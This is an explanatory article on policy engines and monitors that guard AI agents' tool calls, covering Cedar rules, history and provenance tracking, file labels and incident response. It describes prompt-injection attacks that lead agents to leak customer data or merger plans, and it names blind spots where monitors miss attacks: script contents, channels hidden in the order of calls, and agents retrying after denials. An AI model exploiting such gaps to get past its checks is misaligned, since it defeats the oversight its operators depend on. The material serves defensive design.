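# Policy Engines and Rule Sets as Guardrails for AI Agents: Updating Rules After Incidents, and the Limits of Rules

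## How a policy engine decides whether an agent may act

A policy engine for AI agents is software that checks each action an agent proposes against a set of written rules and decides whether to allow it, block it, or hold it until a person approves. An agent here is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, which are ordinary programs such as those that look up a customer's record, send an email, run a command or pay out money. The engine is one kind of guardrail, which is any mechanism outside the task that limits what an agent does.

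Operating systems have checked requests against rules for more than half a century. AI agents introduce a new kind of requester, a model whose next request nobody can predict with certainty. An outsider can also steer the model by planting instructions in a web page or email that it reads, an attack known as prompt injection. Many of the rules are written after an incident, meaning that an agent caused harm or crossed a boundary it was meant to respect. The team responsible adds a rule to prevent the same thing from happening again. Whether the new rule works depends first on how the engine gets from rules to decisions.

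### One call, from proposal to decision

A language model produces text and cannot issue a refund by itself. A surrounding program, the orchestrator, treats some of that text as a tool call, a request that names a tool and gives values for its arguments. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* bases its case for policy engines on this arrangement. Because the model can reach the outside world only through the orchestrator, it argues, a control belongs between the model and the outside world.

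A tool call contains very little information. In AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore*, a tutorial built around a refund tool, the call consists of a method name, the tool's name and a single argument, an amount of 500. It doesn't record what the customer wrote or why the agent concluded that a refund was due.

The tutorial is for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, the platform on which Amazon's cloud division, AWS, runs agents for its customers. Its Policy component left preview in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Every tool call must pass through a gateway, a server between agents and tools. The gateway is the enforcement point, where the engine's decision takes effect. It sends the engine four pieces of information: who is asking (the principal), which tool they want (the action), which gateway the call came through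 (the resource), and the arguments (the context). The engine evaluates its rules on this information and returns a decision, and the gateway then forwards the call to the tool or refuses it.

Computing a decision and enforcing it are separate stages, so an engine can deny a call that still goes through. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes a setting in which the engine evaluates every call and records the result, but the gateway ignores it. This is useful for trials, but a team that leaves the setting on by mistake gets no protection from its rules, even though the log shows denials.

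The third possible outcome is to ask a person, and engines provide it in different ways. PolicyLayer, a vendor of a rival gateway, lists "require approval" as a decision alongside allow and deny. AgentCore has only allow and deny, so it treats an approval as a separate event and permits the sensitive call only after that event has happened. In an example from AWS's *Temporal policies*, an agent may sell shares only if a sale of the same stock and the same number of shares was approved within the previous hour. Approval to sell 100 shares therefore does not permit a sale of 1,000. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial that security engineers still use, called a rule that someone must follow before access a "prescript", and such a rule leaves room for human judgment. AWS is wary of relying on human approval as the main control because of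 approval fatigue, in which people who face too many requests start approving them without proper review.

### Prompts, classifiers and sandboxes

The usual substitute for a policy engine is a sentence in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. The model processes a rule such as "Never refund more than 200" along with everything else it reads. Most of the time it complies, but nothing blocks the refund when it doesn't.

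Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested agents on a simulated airline help desk from the benchmark τ²-bench. A written document tells the agent what the airline allows, but the booking tools carry out any well-formed request, even a forbidden one. With gpt-4o-mini, a cheap and now dated model, 78% of the observed failures were silent, meaning that the database ended up wrong and no tool reported an error. The researchers then added four checks between the agent and the tools. Each was a short function that looked at the proposed call and the current database, then allowed or rejected the call. If a call was rejected, the agent got the reason and could plan again. Success across the 50 tasks rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second run with new random seeds and three times as many trials gave nearly the same gain. A stronger model, gpt-5.2, still triggered the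 checks in 43 of 250 trials, though the team did not replicate this result and calls it suggestive. Similar checks added little in the benchmark's retail setting, where the tools themselves refuse forbidden changes, so the benefit came from having any check outside the model. Hostile input is another reason to have one, because prompt injection can override both the system prompt and the model's safety training, as AWS points out.

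People also confuse policy engines with classifiers, which are models trained to score text as safe or unsafe. Someone has to choose the score above which a call is blocked. In AWS's example, a rule forbids a call when the score for violent content exceeds 0.7, and the team lowers the threshold to 0.65 after watching real traffic. A lower threshold lets fewer threats through but blocks more legitimate requests. A refund limit doesn't depend on an estimated score, because a rule can check exactly whether an amount is below 200. Classifiers are useful where no exact condition exists, as with the tone of a message. AgentCore therefore lets a rule use a classifier's score as one of its conditions, though the resulting decision is only as reliable as the score.

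A sandbox restricts an agent by putting certain files, networks or tools out of its reach. In the extreme case, which Saltzer and Schroeder call complete isolation, no information or control flows between compartments. A sandbox can include or exclude the refund tool, but it can't limit refunds by amount. A policy engine is for tools that the agent needs but should use only in some ways.

In practice, policy checks and limits on what an agent can reach overlap and depend on each other. AgentCore works out which tools the current rules would deny under any arguments and leaves them off the list it gives the agent. More importantly, the policy engine depends on limits outside it, because an engine at a gateway checks only the traffic through that gateway. If the same agent can also run shell commands with network access and a payment credential, the refund rule covers only one of several ways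 it could send money, and a sandbox is needed to block the others.

### What a checkpoint has to satisfy

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out the conditions for a trustworthy checkpoint. It came from a panel that the US Air Force had asked how people with different security clearances could safely share one computer. The panel's main concern was a legitimate user who runs hostile programs from inside the system. Similarly, AWS now advises customers to treat the language model in an agent as an untrusted actor.

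Anderson's panel proposed a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. It had to meet these requirements:

- It must be tamper-proof. If someone can alter the checker, its verdicts are worthless.
- It must always be invoked. If some group of programs may skip the check, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same standards.
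- It must be small enough to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that the first two conditions hold.

Anderson applied these requirements to a commercial machine of the day, the Honeywell 635 with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which resembled a reference monitor. But programs had to call on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system could not serve as the reference monitor either. It had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had already broken into it several times, which showed that it could not protect itself.

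AgentCore meets these standards reasonably well. The engine and its rules sit outside the agent's code, so a manipulated model cannot rewrite them unless someone has given the agent a tool or credential that lets it do so. The engine checks every call that goes through the gateway, but no others. AgentCore's rule language, Cedar, has no loops or stored state, which keeps evaluation short and guarantees that it finishes. Anderson's third requirement, small size, applies to the checker, and a small checker can still run a very large set of rules. Cedar's designers use separate software to check the rules by translating them into mathematical formulas and searching them for logical errors.

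The reference monitor also assumes that the system has already identified every user correctly. The AgentCore tutorial switches off caller authentication for simplicity, but advises against doing so in production. Without authentication, the policy engine has no caller identity to check against a rule about who may issue refunds.

Before writing any particular rule, designers must decide what the engine does with requests that no rule covers. Coverage, the share of actions on which some rule in force gives a decision, is rarely complete, because tools multiply and their arguments vary. The engine can block uncovered requests (default deny), which makes the rules an allowlist, or let them through (default allow), which makes the rules a denylist. Saltzer and Schroeder argued for default deny under the name "fail-safe defaults", a principle they credit to E. Glaser. They reasoned that it makes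 mistakes easier to notice. If a rule writer forgets to permit a legitimate action, a user quickly complains, but if the writer forgets to forbid a dangerous one, the system keeps working normally and the error can go unnoticed until someone exploits it.

Default deny blocks some legitimate actions (over-blocking), and somebody has to keep writing permissions as the agent's work changes. In their airline experiment, Reddy and colleagues instead allowed any call that no check rejected, and they also allowed the call when a check crashed. Allowing calls after a crash is defensible in a study of task success, because a buggy check then cannot spoil runs that would have gone well. In front of a payment system, the same choice would mean that a fault in the guardrail leaves payments unprotected.

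### How Cedar combines rules

A Cedar rule has an effect, either `permit` or `forbid`, followed by the principal, action and resource it applies to, and then optional conditions. Together these determine the rule's scope, the set of possible actions that meet its condition. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes how the engine evaluates a whole set of rules. If any forbid rule matches the request, the engine denies it. If no forbid rule matches and at least one permit rule does, the engine allows it. If no rule matches, the engine denies the request, so an engine with no rules blocks everything.

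The same procedure can be put in terms of sets. Write P₁, P₂ and so on for the scopes of the permit rules, and F₁, F₂ and so on for those of the forbid rules. Then

allowed requests = (P₁ ∪ P₂ ∪ …) minus (F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ …)

The order of the rules does not affect the decision, because a union is the same whichever set comes first. In a system where the first matching rule wins, moving a line can change what an agent may do. The formula also shows that adding a forbid rule can only shrink the set of allowed requests, while adding a permit rule can only enlarge it and cannot allow a request that a forbid rule matches.

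Take a refund tool that staff in a refund role may use, through an agent, for amounts under 200. In Cedar, with the gateway's identifier abbreviated, the rule reads:

```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway>"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "refund-agent" &&
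  context.input.amount < 200
};
```

The role comes from a claim in the caller's identity token, which the login system issues and the model cannot alter, while the amount comes from the tool call, which the model writes.

A request for 150 from someone in the refund role meets every condition of the permit rule, and no forbid rule exists, so the engine allows it. A request for 250 from the same person fails the last condition, and a request for 150 from someone in the sales role fails the role condition. No other rule matches either request, so the engine denies both by default, without needing a rule that mentions sales staff or large refunds.

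Now suppose the finance team discovers a run of mistaken refunds and wants nothing of 100 or more to go out while it investigates. It adds a second rule:

```
forbid(
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway>"
)
when { context.input.amount >= 100 };
```

| Request | Permit rule matches | Decision before the forbid rule | Forbid rule matches | Decision after |
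|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150, refund role | yes | allow | yes | deny |
| 250, refund role | no | deny | yes | deny |
| 150, sales role | no | deny | yes | deny |
| 80, refund role | yes | allow | no | allow |

Only the first request's outcome changes. It now matches both a permit rule and a forbid rule, and Cedar settles every such conflict in favour of the forbid. The team could have got the same four decisions by editing the permit rule to allow only refunds under 100. But if a colleague later adds a permit rule that lets supervisors refund up to 500, the forbid rule will still hold supervisors below 100, whereas the edit to the first permit rule would not affect them. AWS recommends a forbid rule with no conditions as an emergency stop because it overrides every permission on the gateway.

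An exception to a forbid rule lifts the prohibition but doesn't grant permission, though it is easy to read it as doing both. If the finance team adds an "unless" clause that exempts supervisors from the forbid rule, a supervisor who asks for a refund of 150 is still denied if no permit rule covers supervisors.

According to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*, AgentCore rules are now written in Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that accepts every valid Cedar rule and handles permit and forbid as Cedar does. It adds conditions on what happened earlier in a session, such as the share-sale approval, and on classifier scores.

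### What "deterministic" guarantees

Vendors describe these engines as deterministic. For Cedar, this means that the same request under the same rules always gets the same answer. Asking a language model to judge the request offers no such assurance. Because Cedar is deterministic, an auditor can reproduce a decision from the logged request and the rules in force at the time, and a developer can test a rule before it applies to any agent. The software that analyses Cedar rules also depends on this determinism, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026).

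The engine's inputs can include more than the tool and its arguments. A rule that checks the date can allow a refund in May and deny an identical one in August. Other rules depend on what the agent did earlier in the session or on a classifier's score. The engine still returns the same decision for the same inputs, but a person who sees only the tool call can no longer predict that decision.

A deterministic rule can still give the wrong result if its inputs are false. AWS illustrates Cedar with a rule that forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, and states that any such refund "will also be denied". But the rule takes the order date from the arguments of the tool call, which the model writes. If the model gets the date wrong, or an attacker has persuaded it to use a different one, the rule tests a false date. The refund amount is safer to test because the tool pays out the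 same figure that the rule checked. It would be better to read the order date from the company's records.

A rule may not match what its writers intended. AWS's documentation contains an example, probably by accident. It states a requirement that refunds be "limited to $500 or less" but implements it with a rule that permits amounts under $500. The engine therefore denies a refund of exactly $500, even though it meets the requirement. Cedar's analysis software can find a permit rule that contradicts itself, such as one that requires a customer to be in the gold and platinum tiers at once. The $500 rule doesn't contradict itself, and only someone who knows the intended limit can tell that it is wrong.

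Reddy and colleagues found a much larger error of this kind when they audited their four airline checks one by one. The cancellation check had fired 161 times, correctly each time, and accounted for almost all of the improvement. Another check was just as deterministic but had a precision of 5%, so only about one in twenty of its rejections was correct.

A rule set can also leave something out even if every rule in it is correct. Under the permit rule above, an agent can send a customer 150 and then another 150, for a total of 300, because each request is allowed. Plain Cedar evaluates each request separately and cannot add up the amounts.

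## What a rule can see of an agent's behaviour

Rewording the refund rule would not stop the second payment of 150, since nothing in the engine's input mentions the first.

Let h be everything that has happened up to the moment an agent proposes a call, and let v(h) be the part of h that reaches the policy engine. In any policy engine, a rule is a function of v(h), so if two different histories h₁ and h₂ have v(h₁) = v(h₂), every rule gives the same decision in both. If one history is legitimate and the other is a violation, the rule writer has to block both or allow both.

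Rule languages for agents differ mainly in how much they put into v(h). The simplest languages use the arguments of one call. Others add stored state, the sequence of past calls, or provenance, which is a record of where a piece of data came from and what it passed through. Some also let a rule call a language model to interpret a text. One example for comparing them is a company whose support agent can look up customer records, read files and send email, sometimes to outside partners. Customer records must not leave the company.

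### The arguments of one call

AgentCore generates the vocabulary of its rules from the gateway's tool manifest, which lists each tool's parameters and their types. AWS's *Schema constraints* describes the resulting limits. Apart from the caller's identity, the only context an ordinary rule can use is `context.input`, which holds the call's parameters. A rule can use a tool's output only in combination with AWS's content guardrails. Rule writers also cannot define new types, such as "customer record", for rules to refer to.

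For an email tool with the parameters `to` and `body`, the company's requirement might become:

```
forbid(
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"EmailTool___send_email",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway>"
)
unless { context.input.to like "*@<company-domain>" };
```

The asterisk stands for any text, so the rule blocks all email to outside addresses. This prevents customer records from leaving through this tool, but it also blocks a price list. The company could instead search the body for text such as "Customer no.", which would catch a pasted record but miss the same facts written in an ordinary sentence.

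Suppose the agent emails a partner to say that Maria Keller moved to Lyon in March. It may have found this in a press release or in her customer record. The recipient and body are the same in both cases, so a rule that checks only the call's arguments cannot allow one email and block the other.

### Stored state

A check that can query the company's databases can use facts that neither the agent nor the user can distort. The airline checks that Reddy and colleagues tested work this way. In one task, the customer gives a false account of the situation to get a cancellation that the airline's policy forbids. Agents with the checks handled this task correctly in all 16 runs, while agents without them did so at most once in 16, because the checks relied on the booking record rather than the customer's account.

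The overall gain in that experiment came mostly from the 26 tasks in which a check rejected something. Success on those rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, a difference small enough to be chance. The agent also became more consistent, solving 26% of tasks on all five attempts with the checks, compared with 8% without them. A rejection did not always lead to a solution. On one task the agent kept running into the same check and failed all five times. The team did not measure delay, though each check needs only a database read and no extra call to a model.

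With this information, the company can write a better rule, one that rejects the export of a customer's record unless the recipient is that customer or a partner with a contract to process customer data. The rule can check the recipient against the company's database, which lists every customer's registered address and every such partner. This works when the call specifies a record. The email about Maria Keller doesn't identify one, and looking up her record did not change the database, so the rule has the same input as it would if the sentence came from a press release.

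Reddy and colleagues limit their claims to rules that can be checked from the current state and the call's arguments. One of their own checks goes slightly beyond this limit, because it blocks changes to any record that the agent has not read in the current session and so requires a log of what the agent has done.

### The sequence of past calls

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, present a rule language built around such a log. A Sapien policy describes which sequences of tool calls an agent may make, using the notation of regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text. A dot means "then", a plus sign means "or", and an asterisk means "any number of times". The engine denies any call that cannot come next in the pattern. In this notation, the company's requirement could be:

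```
(read_file + send_email)* .
(read_record + read_file + send_email(to=PREDICATE(is_internal)))*
```

`is_internal` is a short Python function that checks whether an address is internal. Until the agent looks up a customer record, the first line applies and the agent may email anyone. After the first lookup, the second line applies, which allows emails only to internal addresses. The rule now treats the two emails about Maria Keller differently, because only one of them follows a lookup.

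A policy can also store the result of a call and test later calls against it. If a user asks the agent to refund whoever sent money last week, the policy can require the agent to list the transactions first and then pay only a sender and an amount that appear in the list. To enforce this, the engine converts the policy's pattern of calls into a finite automaton, a diagram of states connected by permitted calls. It tracks every state the agent could be in, together with the results stored on the way to that state.

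In Sapien, a language model writes a new policy for each task, because a payment that is right when the user asked for a refund would be theft if they had asked for a summary of the inbox. The model writes the policy from the user's request and the tool documentation, before the agent reads anything an outsider could have planted. Sapien's test results therefore depend on how well the model writes policies as well as on what the policy language can express.

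The team tested security by assuming that an attacker had full control of the agent, then checking whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. Cases that automated checks could not settle were reviewed by hand. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 short tasks in office work, banking and travel, Sapien ruled out 93–95% of 949 attacks, depending on the model. Simple lists of permitted tools, also generated for each task, ruled out 83–87%.

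Toolathlon is the harder test, with 108 longer tasks and attacks that the team wrote to use the same tools as the task itself. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, Sapien ruled out 65% of these attacks, while the tool lists ruled out 32%. Most of the successful attacks, 82% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon, depended on meaning. Usually the harmful part was the text of a file or message that the agent had permission to write.

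Checking a call against a pattern took less than a millisecond, but writing the policy took an average of 148 seconds per Toolathlon task. Agents got past 84% of denials within one retry on Toolathlon. On AgentDojo, they followed only 17 of 54 denials with an allowed call, mostly because the task could not be completed without the blocked call.

A history rule can block harmless emails. After a single lookup, the support agent can't send a price list to a partner for the rest of the session. The rule can also miss a violation when agents divide the work. Suppose the support agent passes its notes to a second agent that writes the company's emails. The second agent's history contains only an incoming message and an outgoing email, as it would if the notes came from a press release.

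### The provenance of data

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a monitor called FORGE that follows data from one agent to another. It records every message, tool call and tool result as a node in a graph, and draws an edge from each event to any later event that it may have influenced. Rules query this graph in Datalog, a logic language originally developed for databases. The company's requirement takes three lines:

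```
CustomerData(e) :- RecordLookup(e).
CustomerData(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), CustomerData(d).
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), CustomerData(a).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if". The first line marks the result of every record lookup. The second marks any event that depends on a marked event, and because the line refers to itself, this works across any number of steps. The third denies any marked external send. The second agent's email depends on the message it received, which depends on the lookup, so FORGE blocks it. The same email based on a press release is not marked, so FORGE allows it.

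The result depends on how complete the graph is. FORGE adds edges only where someone has connected it to the software, so the graph misses any other traffic. If the first agent saves its notes to disk and the second opens the file later, the mark is lost unless FORGE records the link between writing and reading.

The graph can also contain too many edges. FORGE can't detect which parts of the input a language model used, so it treats each message from the model as dependent on the whole input. After one lookup, everything the support agent writes carries the mark, including the price list. Within a single agent, the three-line rule is therefore about as crude as the history rule.

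The team found a partial remedy when it compared two policies on AgentDojo. One, taken from earlier work, blocks any consequential action once untrusted content has entered the agent's context. The other checks whether the user requested the action and where its target came from. Attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time under either policy, compared with 14.1% without one. The agent completed 83.7% of its tasks with no policy, 33.2% under the first policy and 62.5% under the second.

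FORGE tested its policies in MALADE, a working multi-agent system in which five agents search a US drug-label database for links between medicines and health problems. A rule required a supervisor's approval for each agent session that queried the database. In 15 trials without enforcement, agents made 40 unapproved queries, and with enforcement they made none. FORGE also tested a prompt injection that told an agent to email secret merger plans to an outsider. An instruction in the prompt not to leak data failed in all five trials. FORGE's policies stopped the leak every time, and that block doesn't depend on chance. Five trials are weak evidence of how often such an attack works in general.

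| Experiment | Task success, without and with rules | Mean time per run, without and with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues, airline | 29.6% → 42.0% | no measurement |
| Tiffany and colleagues, AgentDojo | 1 to 5 fewer of 97 tasks, depending on the model | 12–62 s → 66–144 s |
| Tiffany and colleagues, Toolathlon | within 4% of the agent without rules | 548 s → 679 s |
| Palumbo and colleagues, airline | 74.7% → 81.5% | 67.1 s → 70.7 s |
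| Palumbo and colleagues, retail | 86.3% → 87.4% | 63.8 s → 63.6 s |
| Palumbo and colleagues, MALADE | 15 of 15 → 15 of 15 | 59.4 s → 67.3 s |
| Palumbo and colleagues, AgentDojo | 83.7% → 62.5% | 5.9 s → 7.7 s |

The rows come from different models and methods, so they aren't a ranking of the systems. They do suggest that rules help an agent finish its work when the task itself requires following a policy. In the airline tasks, a booking that breaks the airline's policy counts as a failure, so a rule that blocks it gives the agent another chance. AgentDojo's tasks have no such policy, and there the rules mostly take away options.

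The airline results also support each other to some extent. Reddy and colleagues saw success with gpt-5.2 rise from 61.2% to 71.6% but had no replication. Palumbo and colleagues, using their own rules and set-up, saw the same model rise from 63.0% to 77.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell slightly, from 82.5% to 81.0%.

### Meaning, as judged by a model

Provenance marks record where a text came from but not what it discloses. If the support agent calculates an average satisfaction score from ten thousand customer records, the score carries the same mark as the records. A rule that blocks text with that mark will block the score too, even though the company may be willing to publish it. To let the score through, a person or a program has to read the text.

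Both Sapien and FORGE let a rule depend on a language model's answer to a question. The company could write a rule that denies a marked email only if a model answers yes to "Does this text reveal facts about an identifiable customer?" This rule would allow the email with the average but block the one about Maria Keller.

Palumbo and colleagues tried something similar with a personal assistant divided into separate agents for a user's private life, manager, project team and clients. When the manager's agent asked whether the user was free that week, the private agent's first draft mentioned doctor's appointments and dinner with parents. A rule used a model to check whether the draft gave reasons for the user's absence. It did, so the rule rejected it. For the second draft, the agent received only the rejected text and the reason it was rejected. Without the underlying records, the agent could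 remove details but had no new ones to add. The final reply listed only times.

The model can be wrong. The team acknowledges that one missed detail is a privacy breach and that nobody has measured how often such checks fail under attack. An attacker may also write text to mislead the model, so Tiffany and colleagues assumed in their security test that models always gave the answer the attacker wanted.

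The damage from a wrong answer depends on how the rule uses that answer. In Sapien, a model's approval is an extra condition on a call that must also satisfy all the exact conditions, so an attacker who fools the model still can't change the recipient or add a second email. The company's rule about marked emails is riskier because the model's answer lifts a prohibition, so fooling the model is enough to send the data out. These questions also add 1.4 to 3.5 seconds per AgentDojo task.

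Even a check that understood every message perfectly would miss some leaks. An agent could choose between two messages, each harmless on its own, depending on what a customer's record contains. A recipient who knew the arrangement would learn a fact about the customer from the agent's choice. Tiffany and colleagues list the order and timing of permitted calls among the channels that Sapien leaves open.

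### Typed tools and the shell

The rules so far rely on tools with separate, named parameters. In `send_email(to, body)`, the recipient has its own field, so a rule can test it. Coding agents do much of their work through a shell, a general tool that runs commands given as text, so a rule over the arguments has only one string to test. That string may start a script whose effects depend on other files, and predicting those effects requires analysing the program. Tiffany and colleagues consider this more than conditions on arguments can do. In their Toolathlon tests, they switched off the tool for running arbitrary Python and made every policy restrict which shell commands the agent could use.

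*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same command can be harmless one time and leak confidential data the next. In its example, an agent uploads a status report to an outside website, then copies the company's confidential inventory into the report file and runs the same upload command again. Only the second upload should be blocked, but a rule that checks only the command string must treat both the same way.

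Tether, a monitor from a team at Google DeepMind and Google, looks at what a command does when it runs:

1. It runs the command in a temporary copy of the file system and holds back outgoing network requests.
2. It records the command's system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system to open a file or contact a server.
3. It translates these into 11 basic actions, such as read, copy and upload.
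4. It checks the actions against rules. If the rules permit them, it makes the file changes permanent and releases the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

Each file has a label, such as "public" or "sensitive", which carries over to every copy, including copies of copies. In the example, the report becomes sensitive when the inventory enters it, so Tether denies the second upload. A copy command doesn't change the agent's own label, because the data never reaches the model, so the agent can still upload unrelated public files. FORGE's broader marks might prevent this. The company could express its requirement, even for an agent with a shell, by labelling the file of customer records as sensitive and allowing only public files to leave.

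The paper compares Tether with other engines on these points. It describes Cedar as stateless and lacking information about a command's effects. Dogwood, the extension of Cedar that AgentCore now uses, has a log of events but no labels on files, so its rules can follow data only over a fixed number of steps. AWS also offers Dogwood with a sandbox, Strands Box, that controls a restricted built-in shell. The Google team could not test that combination because the built-in shell does not run arbitrary Linux programs. The comparison is therefore one developer's assessment of a competitor's design, without a direct test.

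The team tested Tether by replaying recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. Tether stopped all 344 harmful runs and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless ones, or 4.7%. In 17 of those false alarms, the agent had searched through many files at once and opened a secret one along the way. Tether can't detect whether the agent used what it opened, so it treated the secret file as used.

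The perfect score covers only runs in which Tether could trace and model every action. Among the other replayable runs, 28.2% on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other required someone to judge content, for example when an agent makes a malicious change to a file it is allowed to edit. The developers also refined their rules by trying them on benchmark runs, so the result doesn't show how well the rules would work on unfamiliar tasks. Because the runs were recordings, the experiment could not show whether agents would still finish their work after a denial. The tracing slowed the experiments considerably, but the paper gives no figure for the delay.

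On the same runs, the team tested Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's Claude Code in which a language model reviews each command before it runs. It caught 91.6% of the harmful runs and raised false alarms on 9.7% of the harmless ones. When the team gave it Tether's rules as text, false alarms fell to 3.5%, but it caught only 89.2% of the harmful runs. It missed attacks inside scripts because the command line it reviewed showed no sign of them. The team chose runs that Tether could model, which favours Tether, but that choice does not explain the missed script attacks.

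### What a monitor can enforce by halting

A policy engine could not enforce some requirements even if it had a complete and accurate record of everything an agent did. Fred Schneider proved this in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) for monitors that observe a running program and can only halt it. Sistla and colleagues cite his result as a limit on Tether, and it applies equally to other engines that can only observe and block actions.

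Schneider showed that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. A property here is a set P of acceptable runs. It is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that cannot be extended to a run in P. A violation therefore occurs at a definite moment, and the monitor can halt the program just before it.

"The agent never sends an external email after looking up a customer record" is a safety property, because the first such email breaks it and nothing the agent does later can repair that. "Every customer who asks for a copy of their record eventually receives one" is not a safety property, because the agent might still send the copy however long the customer has waited. The monitor can therefore never detect a definite failure, and halting the agent would only guarantee one. Similarly, Sapien cannot stop a prompt injection that persuades an agent to stop working,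 because the agent then makes no forbidden call.

Adding a deadline to a requirement makes it a safety property. If an agent must act within 30 days, the requirement qualifies because a monitor can detect a violation on day 31. But the monitor can't prevent the violation, because halting the agent doesn't stop the deadline from passing.

The company's requirement is a safety property if it means that no marked data goes to an outside address. It could also mean that outsiders learn nothing about customers, in which case whatever an outsider observes would have to be the same no matter what the records contained. To check this, a monitor would have to compare the actual run with runs that never took place, but it can watch only the actual run. Labels and provenance marks approximate this stricter requirement, but they block some harmless emails and can still miss what an outsider infers from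 not receiving an email.

Schneider's monitor ends the run, whereas most policy engines for agents refuse a single call, give a reason and let the agent continue. The reason can be useful. Reddy and colleagues note that some of their improvement may have come from the explanations the agent received, but they did not test that effect separately.

A monitor that can alter actions can do more than one that can only halt them. FORGE can change an outgoing web request, for example by adding a password or key, so that the agent never has to hold the secret. A monitor of this kind could also remove customer details from an email and send the rest, or send a customer the requested copy of their record if the agent had not done so. But it has to work out what the right action is, and it is harder to keep small enough to verify, as Anderson's panel required. If it redacts an email badly, the email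 still reaches the recipient, whereas an email it refuses by mistake stays unsent.

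## How an incident becomes a rule

Suppose the company discovers that its support agent has exported the customer table to a file and emailed the file to an outside address. The email tool takes a recipient, a body and an attachment path, and the rules let the agent email partners outside the company, so the engine allowed the call. The company cannot recall the email.

The usual reference for what to do next is SP 800-61, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The latest revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), replaced a 2012 guide that arranged the work in a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Most incidents then were narrow and over within a day or two, so a team could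 wait until the end to draw lessons. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and the new advice is to share lessons as soon as someone identifies them. The revision groups the work under six functions (Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover) and adds an improvement category that collects lessons from all of them.

It no longer explains how to carry out each activity, because the details change too often and vary too much between organisations. The early steps below follow it closely, and the steps for testing a rule come from ordinary engineering practice.

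| Step | What the company does | Nearest part of NIST's guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Spots the file in a daily report of outgoing attachments and declares an incident | Detect |
| Contain | Blocks the agent's email tool and asks the recipient to delete the file | Respond |
| Recover | Has staff answer partners by hand, then restores the agent's email | Recover |
| Find the cause | Reconstructs the session from the log | Respond |
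| Decide what to change | Chooses between a rule, the prompt, the tools and other measures | Identify |
| Draft the rule | Writes a condition that matches the incident | Protect |
| Replay | Runs the draft on past calls | None specific, though changes need a risk assessment |
| Run without enforcement | Records what the draft would block in live traffic | None specific |
| Enforce | Lets the rule block calls | Protect |
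| Review or retire | Checks whether the rule is still needed | Identify (improvement) |

These steps overlap. The quickest way to contain the incident is a forbid rule that blocks every use of the email tool, but the agent can't do its job without email. Nelson and colleagues suggest judging such measures by how long they may last: an emergency workaround for hours, a temporary one for perhaps two weeks, or a permanent solution. They also advise fixing the root cause before a restored system returns to production. If the company can't wait for that fix, it needs a narrower temporary rule that makes it safe to switch email back on.

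### What the log must contain

The same email could have several causes. An employee may have asked the agent to send the file, or the request may have come from an outsider's message. The agent may have picked the wrong address from a contact list. A fault in the export tool may have returned the whole table when the agent asked for only a few campaign contacts. Each cause requires a different change, and investigators can't identify the cause from a log that records only the final email call.

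Nelson and colleagues advise investigators to establish the sequence of events, work out which systems and data each event involved, and look for underlying causes. For an agent, that requires at least the following entries:

| Log entry | Question it settles |
|---|---|
| Every call's full arguments and the tool's reply | Did the email go out, to whom, and with which file? |
| A digital fingerprint of each file the agent read, wrote or attached | Was the attachment the export, perhaps under a new name? |
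| The user's request and every text the agent read, with its source | Who wanted the file sent? |
| The caller's identity and the session number | On whose behalf did the agent act? |
| The engine's decision, the rules that matched and the version of the rule set | Did the engine allow the call, never receive it, or deny it while the gateway ignored denials? |
| Any outside facts available to the rules, such as the recipient's status as a partner | Would a rule that used this fact have blocked the call? |

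The company should also search other sessions for the same fingerprint and recipient. Nelson and colleagues warn that without this kind of search, a team can underestimate an incident and let it continue elsewhere.

A log this detailed is sensitive, so only authorised staff should have access to it, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit it. Storing fingerprints of files instead of their contents avoids a second copy of the customer data, but then nobody can later test a rule that depends on those contents.

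Suppose the log shows that the agent exported the customer table after a partner's email asked for "the list for the renewal campaign". No employee had requested the export. The immediate cause is that the agent treated an outsider's message as an instruction. A deeper cause is that a support agent could export the whole table.

### Whether a rule is the right change

NIST's guidance lists four responses to a risk: accept it, mitigate it, transfer part of it to someone else, or avoid it. If no support task needs the whole customer table, the company can avoid the risk by taking the export tool away from the agent. Removing the tool is simpler than writing a rule about where exports may go, and it also prevents the file from leaking in ways nobody has thought of. Changing the prompt might make the agent more careful with partners' requests, but it would not block anything.

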